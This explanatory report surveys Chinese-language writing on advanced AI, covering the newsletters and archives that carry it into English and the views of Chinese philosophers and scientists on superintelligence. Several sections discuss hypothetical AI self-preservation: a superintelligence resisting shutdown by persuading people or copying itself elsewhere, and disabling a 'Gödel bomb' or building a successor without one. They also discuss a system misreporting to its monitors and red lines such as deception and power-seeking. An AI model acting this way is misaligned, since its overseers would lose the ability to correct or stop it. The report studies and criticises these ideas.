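# Chinese-language writing on advanced AI and civilisation, and why so little of it is read in the West

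## Background: who writes about advanced AI in Chinese, and how the writing reaches English

Philosophers, scientists, journalists and novelists in China have written a good deal about advanced AI and what it might do to civilisation. English-language readers see little of this work, mostly through a handful of newsletters and translation projects, several of which are largely one-person efforts.

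In 2018 Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, devoted a whole issue of his newsletter on Chinese AI to a long essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who treats superintelligence as a threat to human existence. The issue's title, *The Bostrom of China?*, compares Zhao with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide English-language readership. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ding was the China lead for the AI governance programme. Yet Ding wrote that he had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed the essay along. A professor of political philosophy then told him that Zhao was "very influential" in China.

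Artificial general intelligence (AGI, 通用人工智能) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Some translators render the Chinese term as "general-purpose AI". Superintelligence (超级智能) means AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Some writers expect it to arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which each AI does the research that produces a more capable one. Alignment (对齐) is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend.

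### Where the writing appears

This report covers writing first published in Chinese, mostly in mainland China. Authors in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the diaspora also publish in Chinese, but under different political conditions, so their work needs to be labelled by origin.

Some Chinese writing on advanced AI appears in academic journals and books, where philosophers and scientists write for their colleagues. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises one scientist's paper on superintelligence. The paper ends with a line from Alan Turing in Classical Chinese. *Beijing Cultural Review* (文化纵横), a quarterly journal with a large online presence, carries longer political and cultural essays for general readers. One of these essays sets out two paths for AI, and Ding's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* brought it to English readers.

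Party and state media print the official position, and a large class of scholars makes a living by explaining it. These scholars often work at research centres attached to ministries. Nadège Rolland of the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, likened the Party's documents to scripture and the scholars to priests who interpret it, at a panel that the Center for Strategic Translation held in Washington. The same person may write in very different styles. David Ownby, a historian and translator on the panel, had translated several elegant foreign-policy essays by Yuan Peng, a senior official and expert on relations with the United States. He then tried a piece on national security that Yuan had written as head of his institute and found it "almost incomprehensible".

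Think tanks also publish reports. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, publishes on AI policy and tests AI systems for safety. Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, run research institutes, and Tencent's also covers the social sciences and humanities.

Much of the daily argument happens on WeChat, the messaging app that most Chinese people use. Anyone can open an "Official Account" there and send articles to subscribers, so ministries, newspapers, companies and individual commentators all publish on it. ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide* lists a wide range of AI accounts. AI Era and Synced, both founded in 2015, cover research and products. AIstory, which is newer, publishes long reported articles, including one on why the chatbot DeepSeek gave low-level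 bureaucrats more busywork. WeChat often restricts comments, so readers who want to debate go to Zhihu, a question-and-answer forum similar to Quora. Liberal debate on Zhihu peaked in the 2010s, but scholars and engineers still post there.

Some Chinese novelists also hold developed views on technology and power. *The Morning Star of Lingao*, for instance, is a cult novel about time travel and industrialisation, and its main author has discussed AGI in an English-language interview.

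### Routes into English

Ding translates government documents, think-tank papers, press articles and posts from independent accounts for his newsletter, *ChinAI*, because on many questions about Chinese AI, he writes, "the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people themselves". In some issues he previews ten recent Chinese articles, and readers vote on which one he should translate next. Paying subscribers' votes count for more. In the July 2026 round, *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, six of the ten articles were about companies and their products. Another was an essay by Ruixiang Li of Xiamen University, who argues that American AI giants have become quasi-sovereign powers and that China should keep its own firms from doing the same. Both readers who voted in the comments ranked Li's essay first or second. Ding, now an assistant professor at George Washington University,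 marked the newsletter's eighth year in April 2026 and was still publishing almost every week that spring.

Jordan Schneider's ChinaTalk has changed more since it began. It started as ChinaEconTalk, a podcast with a newsletter of weekly translations from WeChat, according to Schneider's old profile at DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. It now publishes mostly original analysis and interviews in English, on chips, defence and trade as well as AI. Schneider and colleagues put out more than 150 newsletter editions in 2025 and reached 65,000 subscribers, according to ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review*. In early October 2026 ChinaTalk was posting almost daily, including a guest round-up of the year's best Chinese short fiction.

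Sinification is closer to a translation service. Thomas des Garets Geddes, a former analyst at MERICS, a German research institute on China, founded and edits it. He aims to show the world as China's "establishment intellectuals" see it, meaning scholars who work within the system and write with some freedom inside its limits. He reports a readership of over 10,000. In October 2025 Sinification translated Di's *China's AI Strategy*, which mixes optimism about China's AI industry with a much gloomier view of what AI may do to societies. Since January 2026 it has also supplied a monthly digest to Sinocism, Bill Bishop's newsletter on Chinese politics (Sinocism, 2026). The editors choose the texts themselves but draft the summaries with AI, according to a note in Sinocism's *Advantage Does Not Equal Victory* (2026). They were still producing the digest at the end of August.

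Two other newsletters explain China more than they translate Chinese writing. Patrick Zhang, who writes Geopolitechs, spent eleven years in China's foreign ministry before joining a global technology company. In *About Geotechnopolitics*, he describes the newsletter as a personal project on technology and world politics. He covers Chinese regulation closely and sometimes shares an article by a Chinese professor. Geopolitechs published nine posts in April 2025. Afra Wang's Concurrent is about culture, and she writes in English about what Chinese founders read, who they think should carry AI forward, and what *The Morning Star of Lingao*'s author thinks of AGI. Her most recent post is from September 2026.

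New English-language sources on Chinese AI keep appearing. Safe AI Forum, the American non-profit that published *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*, tracks Chinese AI governance and safety. An analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute has started AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on China's AI industry.

The translation archives, by contrast, are run by institutions and aim to build a lasting stock of documents. The US government no longer sells the public its own translations of foreign media. In 2020 the Heritage Foundation's *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency* called for better use of openly published Chinese sources and better coordination among the people who study them. Universities and think tanks have filled part of the gap. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019, and its *Letter from the Director* (2026) lists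 foreign-language skill among the center's founding ideas. CSET staff translate plans, laws and standards. They also run Scout, a search tool for Chinese-language technology news with e-mail alerts, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) gives the editors' selections up to late July. DigiChina does similar work on technology law and policy, and had published more than 80 translations and analyses by the time of Stanford's interview with its director, *Q&A with Graham Webster*.

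Interpret: China, a project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, covers a wider range of texts. It began in February 2022 with money from the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. Its staff and outside experts weigh who wrote a text, how often others cite it, and whether it gives the official line or a novel argument that, CSIS says, "might impact the policymaking process". The latest commentary in CSIS's *Interpret* listing, from April 2024, is about Chinese views of AI risk.

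The Center for Strategic Translation followed in November 2022. Its launch essay in *Palladium*, *Why We Need the Center for Strategic Translation* (2022), argued that China policy now affects too many people to be left to a few specialists. The foundation that publishes *Palladium* also set up the Center, so the magazine was not a disinterested outlet. Besides translating, the Center planned seminars to teach journalists, graduate students and government analysts to read Party documents. Its director, Tanner Greer, is now deputy director of an Open Source Observatory at the Council on Foreign Relations, according to FPRI, a think tank where he is also a fellow. The China Open Source Observatory uses the Center's old mission statement, including its first line, "China darkens as it climbs in power", so it is almost certainly a continuation of the Center.

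Ownby launched his site, Reading the China Dream, in 2018, while a professor at the Université de Montréal, to follow how Chinese intellectuals seek an identity that is both modern and Chinese (Kalavinka Advisors, *Intellectuals, Secret Societies and China Observations*). At the Washington panel he said that American strategic concerns do not guide him, and that most of the writers he reads hardly ever mention Xi Jinping. He also translates for academic publishers, and CACR (2023), a research group that interviewed him, lists Xu Jilin's *Rethinking China's Rise* and the anthology *Voices from the Chinese Century* among this work. Such books give a single author far more room than a newsletter can, but they take years to appear.

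Chinese institutions publish in English themselves. CSET's translation of the Party's proposal for the latest Five-Year Plan, *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*, notes that the state news agency Xinhua had already issued an English version under a slightly different title. The business magazine Caixin publishes reporting and commentary in English, much of it for subscribers only. Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, writes English reports on AI safety in China.

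More writing passes from English into Chinese than the other way. A Chinese member of the audience at the Washington panel said that Chinese academics read American papers in the original, while Westerners seldom do the same with Chinese papers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports on more than 60 pieces in mainland media about four Western essays on advanced AI. The coverage was prompt and credible, though it often avoided discussing rivalry with the United States and the Party's control. Chinese editors also cut or change material when they translate. When the business site 36Kr translated a ChinaTalk article on AI companions, its editors dropped the passage on the government's worries about the birth rate and changed "Great Firewall" to "Great Wall".

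### A short chronology

In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Foreign interest in Chinese sources on AI grew quickly afterwards. ChinAI and Reading the China Dream began in 2018, CSET in 2019 and Interpret: China in early 2022. The Center for Strategic Translation published the case for its work about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Many of the projects that help English readers follow China therefore predate the current AI boom, and their founders were thinking mainly of Chinese politics and industrial policy.

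In January 2025, DeepSeek, a young company in Hangzhou, drew Western readers' attention back to Chinese AI. Its cheap and capable model sent American technology shares tumbling, as The China Week (2025) reported, and reached 100 million downloads within weeks. Tony Peng, who writes the newsletter Recode China AI, called it "China's ChatGPT Moment" and described how it forced China's technology giants to rethink their plans. The attention did not produce many more specialists. A year later, Schneider was surprised that only "a handful of analysts" worked publicly in English on Chinese technology.

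China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. Yet Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the tone "remarkably subdued". Both descriptions fit, because the planners want AI throughout the economy but ask only for "exploration" of ways towards AGI, and the government's 2026 work report does not mention AGI. English readers soon had the full text, because Anthropic's model Claude produced a complete bilingual version, which Bishop shared as Sinocism's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

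### Four explanations of the gap

Official plans, then, reach English within weeks, while an essay like Zhao's may depend on a friend's recommendation. Four explanations are on offer.

- Too little is available in English, because translators are few and Chinese authors are many.
- Translators choose texts for security purposes, so they favour policy and military documents over philosophy and fiction.
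- Censorship and borrowing from Western debates leave little original Chinese writing for anyone to translate.
- Key terms change meaning on the way into English, so even people who read the translations may misunderstand them.

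## What Chinese philosophers say about superintelligence and civilisation

Chinese philosophers who write about superintelligence still use the terms of Zhao Tingyang's 2018 essay and argue over the remedies he proposed. Some fear for human survival, while others expect people to live with very capable machines as companions. Bing Song, who edited a volume of their essays in English, thinks old traditions of thought make the Chinese discussion calmer on the whole than the Western one.

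### Zhao Tingyang's near and distant worries

Zhao divides the dangers of AI into near and distant ones. In Ding's summary, the near ones begin with self-driving cars, where Zhao finds a paradox he considers distinct from the trolley problem. He then discusses unemployment, where he argues that Marx failed to foresee high technology, and goes on to how AI may estrange people from each other and to AI weapons. Readers of English-language AI ethics already knew most of these topics in 2018.

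Zhao's distant worry is superintelligence. He gives part of his reasoning in "The Uncertain Gamble of Infinite Technological Progress", a chapter that appeared in English in 2021. He argues that people's ability to reason and reflect on themselves has driven progress. But they also pursue knowledge without limit and keep trying to prove their independence, so scientists may continue past the point where anyone could turn back. Zhao wants researchers to stop before they build a machine that can reflect on itself, because a machine that can examine its own rules may also decide to change them.

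Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that almost any goal would give a capable machine reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, whether or not it reflects on itself in Zhao's sense. Zhao's view implies that a ban on self-reflecting AI would remove the worst danger, but if Bostrom is right, a machine without self-reflection could still be very dangerous.

Zhao also sees some inventions as turning points in history. His term for such a turning point is "ontological event" (存在论事件). *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces how he refined it. In 2022 he applied it to events that give human life and thought a new starting point. A year later he made scale the test, so that an event counts if it changes the structure of a civilisation and the way people exist, whether it begins with a technology or with a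 new institution or belief. AI could meet that definition without killing anyone. Zhao also published a short book on AI in 2022, which Zhou reviewed for English readers in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*. Zhou opens by noting that some people doubt Chinese philosophy is well placed to answer the questions AI raises.

For living safely with superintelligence, Zhao sets some minimum conditions, and Ding lists three:

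- Energy must be so abundant, for instance from extremely efficient solar power, that people and machines have no need to compete for it.
- Engineers must build in a kind of bomb, so that a system destroys itself if it tries to modify its own programming.
- The world needs a new kind of politics on the model of tianxia (天下, "all under heaven"), Zhao's idea of a political order that includes the whole world.

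Abundant energy would remove one motive for conflict, but a machine might still want materials, computing hardware or protection from the people who can switch it off. The political condition is the most ambitious, and the bomb probably depends on it, because a government or company that feared falling behind its rivals would have a good reason to leave the bomb out. So Zhao's plan needs a change in world politics at least as hard as the engineering.

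### The Gödel bomb

Chinese philosophers also discuss a "Gödel bomb", a device that goes off when a program starts to work on its own code. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 used a mathematical sentence that refers to itself to prove that formal systems have limits.

In April 2025 the report *ASI*, by Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher of technology at Fudan University in Shanghai, and his co-authors, listed "designing Gödel bombs" among the philosophical responses to superintelligence. They subtitled it *Minority Report* because they thought that few people yet took superintelligence to be a real prospect. They released it at a forum that, according to Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity's Future* (2025), brought together scholars from several countries. Five months later Yang's view of the bomb had changed, and his *Catastrophic Risks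 of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025) describes it as a thought experiment that its proposer has abandoned.

The proposer is almost certainly Zhao, since he called for a bomb triggered by self-modification in his 2018 essay. His reasons for giving up the idea are harder to establish, but the design has some obvious weaknesses. A system clever enough to rewrite itself may be clever enough to find the trigger and disable it first. It could also leave its own code alone and write a separate successor without a bomb. And harmless repairs would set off the bomb too, unless someone could define in advance which changes were dangerous.

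By June 2026 Zhao had doubts about remedies in general. That month he endorsed Yang's new book on superintelligence in a comment printed in Fudan University's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). He wrote that all the response strategies have shortcomings and "may prove ineffective", and he hoped that time would "be willing to wait for humanity".

### Humans as ends

Yang develops his own proposal by criticising others, including four technical ones. The first is the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's "scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Yang reports that many people find it too idealistic. The second is superalignment, the attempt to align AI far more capable than its overseers. Yang thinks it has a sound basis in logic but requires the weak to defeat the strong. The other two would hold superintelligence back. Developers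 could feed models synthetic data until their abilities decay, an effect researchers call model collapse, or use distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, to produce weaker systems.

He then considers what happens when people order a superintelligence to shut down or destroy itself. The system could talk them out of it or copy itself somewhere safe. Yang wants it to shut itself down because it holds "humans as ends" as its highest principle. The phrase recalls Immanuel Kant, who held that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. A machine that manipulates people into cancelling an order uses them as means to its own survival.

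The principle is attractive, but Yang's machine shuts down because it accepted the principle before the crisis, and getting a machine to accept a principle reliably is the alignment problem again. A system convinced that people would suffer without it might also wrongly conclude that treating them as ends means refusing to shut down. Yang can answer that respecting people includes respecting their decisions, even mistaken ones, but then the machine would be shutting down mainly because it was ordered to.

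Yang sees a risk that a machine could serve people too literally. According to Fudan University, in his book he locates the main threat in "autonomous logic" rather than malevolence, and warns that even an aligned superintelligence could cause a "civilizational reset" if it carried out human goals without limit. He also describes an ideal future agent, which he calls the Fenggu Agent after 风骨 ("wind and bone"), an old Chinese term of praise for vigour and integrity in people and in writing.

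### A contract with superintelligence

Yang has since moved from a single principle to a system of rules. He and his colleagues prepared a report for the 2026 World AI Conference, with advisers from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Peking University and elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues begin by criticising the usual way experts assess AI, which is to identify types of harm, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and then propose controls. The Fudan team thinks this method assumes that AI develops smoothly from narrow to general to super, that experts can sort systems into levels, and that AI is a tool. They argue that superintelligence would break all three assumptions because it would be a new kind of agent and would change the people who deal with it.

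Yang and colleagues take the example of a 36-year-old American man who grew attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and took his own life two months later. His father sued Google. They explain the case using the work of Peter Sloterdijk, a German philosopher who thinks that people always live inside shared spaces. He calls the closest of these, such as the one between mother and child, "bubbles". Nations and religions form "globes", and modern society is "foam", in which people are in touch with each other and yet isolated. Yang and colleagues argue that a chatbot can form a bubble with a user in which only the human has feelings and the chatbot can't be held to any legal or moral obligation. They call the dangers that arise in such spaces "spherical risks".

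The case somewhat supports the idea that dependence builds up over many conversations without any single identifiable failure. It lends less support to the claim that such risks "can neither be quantified" nor repaired by technical means, since researchers could count how many users become dependent and test whether changes to a chatbot reduce the number. Gemini was also not a superintelligence in 2025, so drawing conclusions about the age of superintelligence from this death is an extrapolation.

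As a remedy, the team proposes a contract between people and machines. They write that most contracts between states have been "negative" ones, which countries enter because of scarcity or danger and may leave once they are strong. They want a "positive" contract that both sides value for its own sake. The Chinese edition, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), defines this more warmly than the English one, as a contract that uses intelligent tools to achieve a good life.

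The two editions also differ on the larger question of machine consciousness. The Chinese introduction describes superintelligence as having first-person experience and self-awareness and knowing how to preserve itself, while the English edition says only that agents "may be understood as possessing" such experience. People who read only the English edition will therefore think the team is more cautious about machine minds than the Chinese text shows.

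Yang and colleagues draw on European literature to argue for a contract. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that people escape a war of all against all by giving up some of their liberty to a sovereign, whom he called Leviathan. Yang and colleagues see superintelligent systems in the hands of multinational companies as an "algorithmic Leviathan". Ruixiang Li makes a similar argument in an essay on quasi-sovereign American AI companies. Singling out the companies' systems is a little odd, since Hobbes was writing about the state, and states will also have superintelligent systems if anyone does. Yang and colleagues also use the story of Faust, who sells his soul for power, to warn that humanity may trade away its independent judgement for productivity and a false sense that nobody is responsible any more.

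Much of the report is about engineering. The system would monitor its own conversations for signs of moral difficulty, and it would measure them by how badly it predicts what comes next. In simplified form the score is

$F = \sum_t (\ell_t - \ell_t^{*})$

where $\ell_t$ is the prediction error of the working model on piece $t$ of the conversation and $\ell_t^{*}$ is the error of a reference model. If $F$ passes a threshold that people have set, the system stops and hands the problem to a second component, which uses logic with four truth values: true, false, both and neither. In ordinary logic one contradiction allows you to prove anything at all. Here the system can label a conflict, such as a duty to break down a door to save someone and a duty to respect property, as "both", and put it aside without damage to the rest of its reasoning.

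A small language model then explains the conflict in plain words to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. The committee's ruling becomes a new rule in the system. Yang and colleagues aim for the system to catch over 90 per cent of moral conflicts, and for over 95 per cent of its reports to be clear enough for the committee to rule on. They plan to go from preparation to worldwide use in three years.

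The design is unusually concrete for a work of philosophy, so we can say where it might fail. The weakest part is the score, because surprise is not the same as moral difficulty. A rare dialect might score as surprising without raising any moral question, while flattery, which is harmful, might go undetected because it is so common in conversation. The design also assumes that the system reports its difficulties honestly. That may be reasonable for today's medical software, but whether a superintelligence would report honestly is a large part of what is in doubt.

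The report imagines that people will divide into three groups: some will join their minds to machines, some will become technical guardians of the contract, and some will refuse enhancement and live in "ecological reserves". Its boldest idea is that whenever the parties revise the contract, the vote of someone in a reserve would count as much as that of a superintelligence. Yang and colleagues give a strategic reason for this. If the votes were unequal, the contract would be a command, and commands rest on force. A superintelligence would have far more force than humans, so it would have no reason to go on obeying.

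But if people are too weak to enforce a command, they are also too weak to enforce an agreement, so the contract depends on whether the machine values it for its own sake. Equal votes could also leave people outnumbered, because software can copy itself far faster than people can reproduce. The proposal also fits awkwardly with the committee, where human beings have the last word. The team seems aware of some of these problems. In their conclusion they imagine that humanity might cage superintelligence and find the cage open, or sign a contract and find every line "open to reinterpretation".

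The report proposes an "Ethicist AI" to look after the contract. It would map where people's moral judgements agree and where they divide into camps, and leave room for each camp. When two legitimate claims collide, it would look for a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which no party can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the report's example, a conflict over whom to rescue first, the solution gives the young priority in 80 per cent of cases and the old in 20. Yang and colleagues do not state what each side gains or loses under each choice, which is needed to calculate an equilibrium, so the percentages are only an illustration. The Ethicist AI would also test the contract against extreme scenarios. If it found a fault, it would call all the parties together to renegotiate rather than rewrite the terms itself.

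Yang and colleagues discuss when to act using a story from the *Han Feizi*, a classic of political thought from the third century BC. The physician Bian Que warned a duke that he had an illness in the skin, then in the muscles, then in the stomach and intestines, and the duke ignored him each time. When the illness reached the marrow, Bian Que fled because it could no longer be treated. Yang and colleagues match ethical guidelines to the first stage, compulsory regulation to the second, stricter institutional controls to the third and the law to the last. The story supports early action well, and it corrects a fault in schemes that sort risks by severity and ignore how they grow. The match with the law is poor, though, because the illness was untreatable by the last stage, and legal action might also be useless after a superintelligence has escaped control.

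### Bing Song's three reasons for calm

Song directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a foundation-backed research organisation, and previously worked in law and banking. From late 2017, the center held about eighteen months of dialogues between AI scientists and philosophers. A Chinese book of essays from the project came out in February 2020. *Intelligence and Wisdom* (Song, 2021) collects nine pieces from the project in English, most of them translated from the Chinese book. The publisher made Song's introduction and four other chapters, including Zhao's, free to read.

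In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song acknowledges that many Chinese philosophers share Western concerns about human autonomy and the loss of purpose. But she sees "much less panic" in China about existential risk, and she gives three reasons for the difference.

The first is non-anthropocentrism, the view that human beings are not supreme in the universe. Confucians and Daoists place people between heaven and earth, as part of nature, and Buddhists teach that all sentient beings are equal. People who have never thought humans supreme may be less shocked by a machine that surpasses them. Song writes that Daoists already live with stories of immortals, so they could see AI as another kind of super-being.

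Her second reason is that Chinese culture accepts change. The *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, treats constant change as basic to the world. The Daoist Zhuangzi taught people to adapt to change, and Buddhists hold that everything we perceive is impermanent. On this view, a future full of machines would be one more change to adapt to.

The third reason is self-cultivation. All three schools ask people to examine and improve themselves, and hold that a good society begins there. On this view, the danger lies largely in the builders, because people who have not learned to restrain their greed and rivalry will not make a moral machine. The sensible first response is therefore to look inward. Someone could accept this reason, unlike the other two, and still be very frightened.

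Several chapters in the volume support Song. Gai Fei, writing from a religious Daoist standpoint, welcomes superintelligence whether or not it is conscious, because it might help people reach transcendence sooner. She imagines a new class of immortals, the "Digital Celestials". Chenyang Li, a Confucian philosopher, is more measured. He starts from the idea of graded love, which consists of affection towards family, care for people in general and appreciation of things. He places AI among things for now, but says it could move up if it showed it could make ethical decisions.

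Gan Chunsong, also a Confucian, disagrees. He is horrified by the idea of machines that manage emotions and know themselves, since they might form their own goals and use their superior bodies and minds to protect those goals. AI and biotechnology could also disrupt birth and kinship, on which the Confucian idea of society rests. If people cannot avoid conscious machines, he wants them to feel family affection. The Buddhist contributor, Liu Fenghe, sees no such danger, because he thinks machines can never have a consciousness of their own.

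### Whether tradition explains the calm

Song compares whole societies, but she cites no survey, and her evidence comes from philosophers and from ancient texts that most people in China do not consult when they think about technology. A good test would put the same questions to ordinary people and AI researchers in both countries, asking separately whether superintelligence is possible, whether it would be dangerous and whether they worry about it. Polls on whether people like AI products are much more common, but they would not settle the matter, since someone can enjoy a chatbot and still fear more advanced AI.

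Song's own article contains the strongest objection to her explanation. She writes that the human-centred outlook has softened in richer countries but is "still prevalent in rapidly industrializing China". If so, the three schools can hardly explain how most people there feel about AI today. She also finds Confucian scholars the most alarmed group, although Confucianism is one of the three traditions that are supposed to calm people. And she acknowledges that, because AI is not natural, a philosopher who values harmony with nature may want to restrain it, as many in China do.

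Part of the calm has a simpler explanation, which Song mentions in passing. Many Chinese philosophers do not believe that machines will surpass people, and anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible, Chinese or not, has no reason to fear it. Liu's disbelief comes from his Buddhism, but he is calm because of the disbelief, and he would not stay calm for long if he changed his mind about machines.

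Other Chinese philosophers describe the public mood quite differently. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), Han Shuifa (韩水法, 2019) complains that prevailing opinion is pessimistic and defeatist. He writes that people deny that human nature must change, yet feel helpless about where AI is going. This is also an impression, and he offers it as a general diagnosis without singling out China. But Han is a professor at Peking University, and he would have had little reason to write this if the people around him were calm.

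Han is himself an optimist, but for reasons that Song's account does not predict. He defends humanism and does not ask people to accept a modest place among the myriad things. He thinks that people who invent and improve AI also improve their own intellect, and that from now on they must consciously take charge of their own evolution.

*From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, by Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun of Xiamen University, uses ideas familiar to Western philosophers to argue that people and conscious machines could form a harmonious society. It starts from functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, and adds the thesis that the same state can exist in different materials, so a machine could in principle be conscious. It then uses evolutionary theory and game theory to argue for harmony between people and such machines. The word "harmonious"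 may owe something to Confucius or to official slogans, but the argument does not depend on either.

Some Chinese writers do give humanity a special rank. In the spring of 2023 Wang Xingfu (汪行福, 2023), of Fudan's research centre on contemporary foreign Marxism, asked in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* whether ChatGPT would empower people or lure them into deposing themselves. He argues that civilisation so far has rested on natural language and the human brain, and that a machine that handles language could change its underlying logic. If AI became conscious and had no bodily limits on memory or stamina, it might take humanity's throne. Wang describes human pride with the phrase 万物之灵, roughly "the most spiritual of all creatures", from the *Book of Documents*. The book is a Confucian classic, so the canon behind Song's non-anthropocentrism also contains a very flattering view of human beings.

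The Fudan group is mixed in the same way. The team's 2026 report uses its two classical Chinese texts to discuss when to regulate, but takes most of its theory of risk and contract from Sloterdijk, Hobbes, Goethe and the American moral philosopher Thomas Scanlon. The report seeks to go beyond the opposition between people and machines, an aim Song would welcome, but the "humans as ends" principle still puts people at the centre. The computer scientist Xiao Yanghua also puts people at the centre in his endorsement of Yang's book, which Fudan University prints beside Zhao's. He writes that a civilisation without humanity "holds no intrinsic meaning".

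Tradition seems to explain some of what these philosophers think. Gai draws on it for her immortals, and Li for his view that AI belongs among the things people should appreciate. An English-speaking philosopher would be unlikely to start from either. Gan's fear for kinship also comes from tradition. The three schools offer Chinese philosophers a wider choice of ways to think about a powerful non-human being, and these lead some of them towards calm and others towards alarm. Song's three reasons remain a hypothesis about how 1.4 billion people feel about superintelligence, and her remark about industrialising China is a good reason to doubt it.

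## What Chinese scientists, commentators and novelists say about the future of AI

In 2015, Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, wrote about machines that might surpass the human brain. Zhao Tingyang's essay on superintelligence followed three years later. Other scientists, company founders, commentators and novelists have since joined the discussion. They disagree about whether today's language models lead to AGI, whether AI needs a body, and whether machines should learn their values from people.

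### Huang, Zhou and Zhang on risk

In the 2015 article, Huang found no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain". He argued that electronic parts can be faster and smaller than neurons, and that machines can run without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve themselves. He hoped that a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people and that humanity might become part of its evolution, though he admitted he might be too optimistic.

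Huang now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory that opened in 2018. By 2021 he was more worried, and in a paper with six co-authors he traced the dangers of AGI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that people cannot control. Logogram finds the paper muddled. For example, the team proposes using evolutionary algorithms to give AGI human values, then argues in the next paragraph that only simulating the whole human brain could do it.

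Huang distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the atomic bomb, from slow ones, such as pollution from chemical fertiliser. He puts the flood of poor AI-written text among the slow ones. In 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. Two years later he argued that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. But his own laboratory has produced little research on AI safety.

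In a 2026 interview, Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Huang goes further and argues that researchers have already found the path to AGI. That path is to train a Transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to predict the next token, which may be a piece of text, of an image or of a robot's movement. He thinks AGI already exists to some extent, unless the definition requires self-awareness. He also thinks engineers can build these systems before understanding them, just as the Wright brothers flew before aerodynamics was mature.

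The aeroplane comparison supports building useful things early, but it is a poor guide to safety. An early aeroplane crash killed a few people, and engineers could learn from the wreck. A sudden danger on the scale of Huang's atomic bomb might leave nobody able to learn from it. His new view also fits badly with his 2021 paper, in which models that nobody can interpret were a main source of risk.

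Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does much of China's best work on testing AI for dangerous abilities. His guiding idea is the "AI-45° Law". Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-45° Law*, with Zhou as corresponding author, picture a graph with capability $C$ on one axis and safety $S$ on the other. Ideally the two rise at the same rate, so that

$\frac{\Delta S}{\Delta C} = 1$

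and progress follows a line at 45 degrees. They call today's systems "crippled AI" because capability has run far ahead of safety. Well below the line are the "red lines", which include AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives people or helps them build weapons. "Yellow lines" come earlier. They are warning thresholds, and a developer whose model passes one has to start much stricter testing.

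The angle has no fixed meaning, because capability and safety have no common unit. Stretching one axis could make a reckless developer look careful. The yellow lines are more useful, since a laboratory can check whether a model is able to help with a cyberattack.

Zhou and his co-authors also rank safety methods. At the bottom, developers train a model on examples of good behaviour. In the middle, people can inspect its reasoning and intervene. At the top, the model reflects on its own decisions and considers what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Zhao Tingyang, by contrast, sees self-reflection as the point of greatest danger and wants researchers to stop before a machine is capable of it.

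Zhang Bo, who helped found the AI research group at Tsinghua University in 1978, worries about both present and future systems. At a conference in 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". His main example was fraud with deepfakes. He wants laws and public pressure to deter deliberate misuse, and thorough testing throughout development to prevent accidents. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security tools, so he has a commercial reason to stress these problems.

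He doubts that people can fully control a fully intelligent machine, since intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. In January 2026 he went further and asked whether machines should align with humans at all, arguing that people are greedy and deceptive and that machines originally were neither. He thinks governing the researchers and users is more important than governing the machines, which is close to Bing Song's point that the danger comes from the builders.

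Language models learn from what people write, which includes a great deal of greed and deceit, so a model would probably pick up those faults even if its developer gave up on alignment. Alignment also requires a system only to serve people's intentions, not to copy their character.

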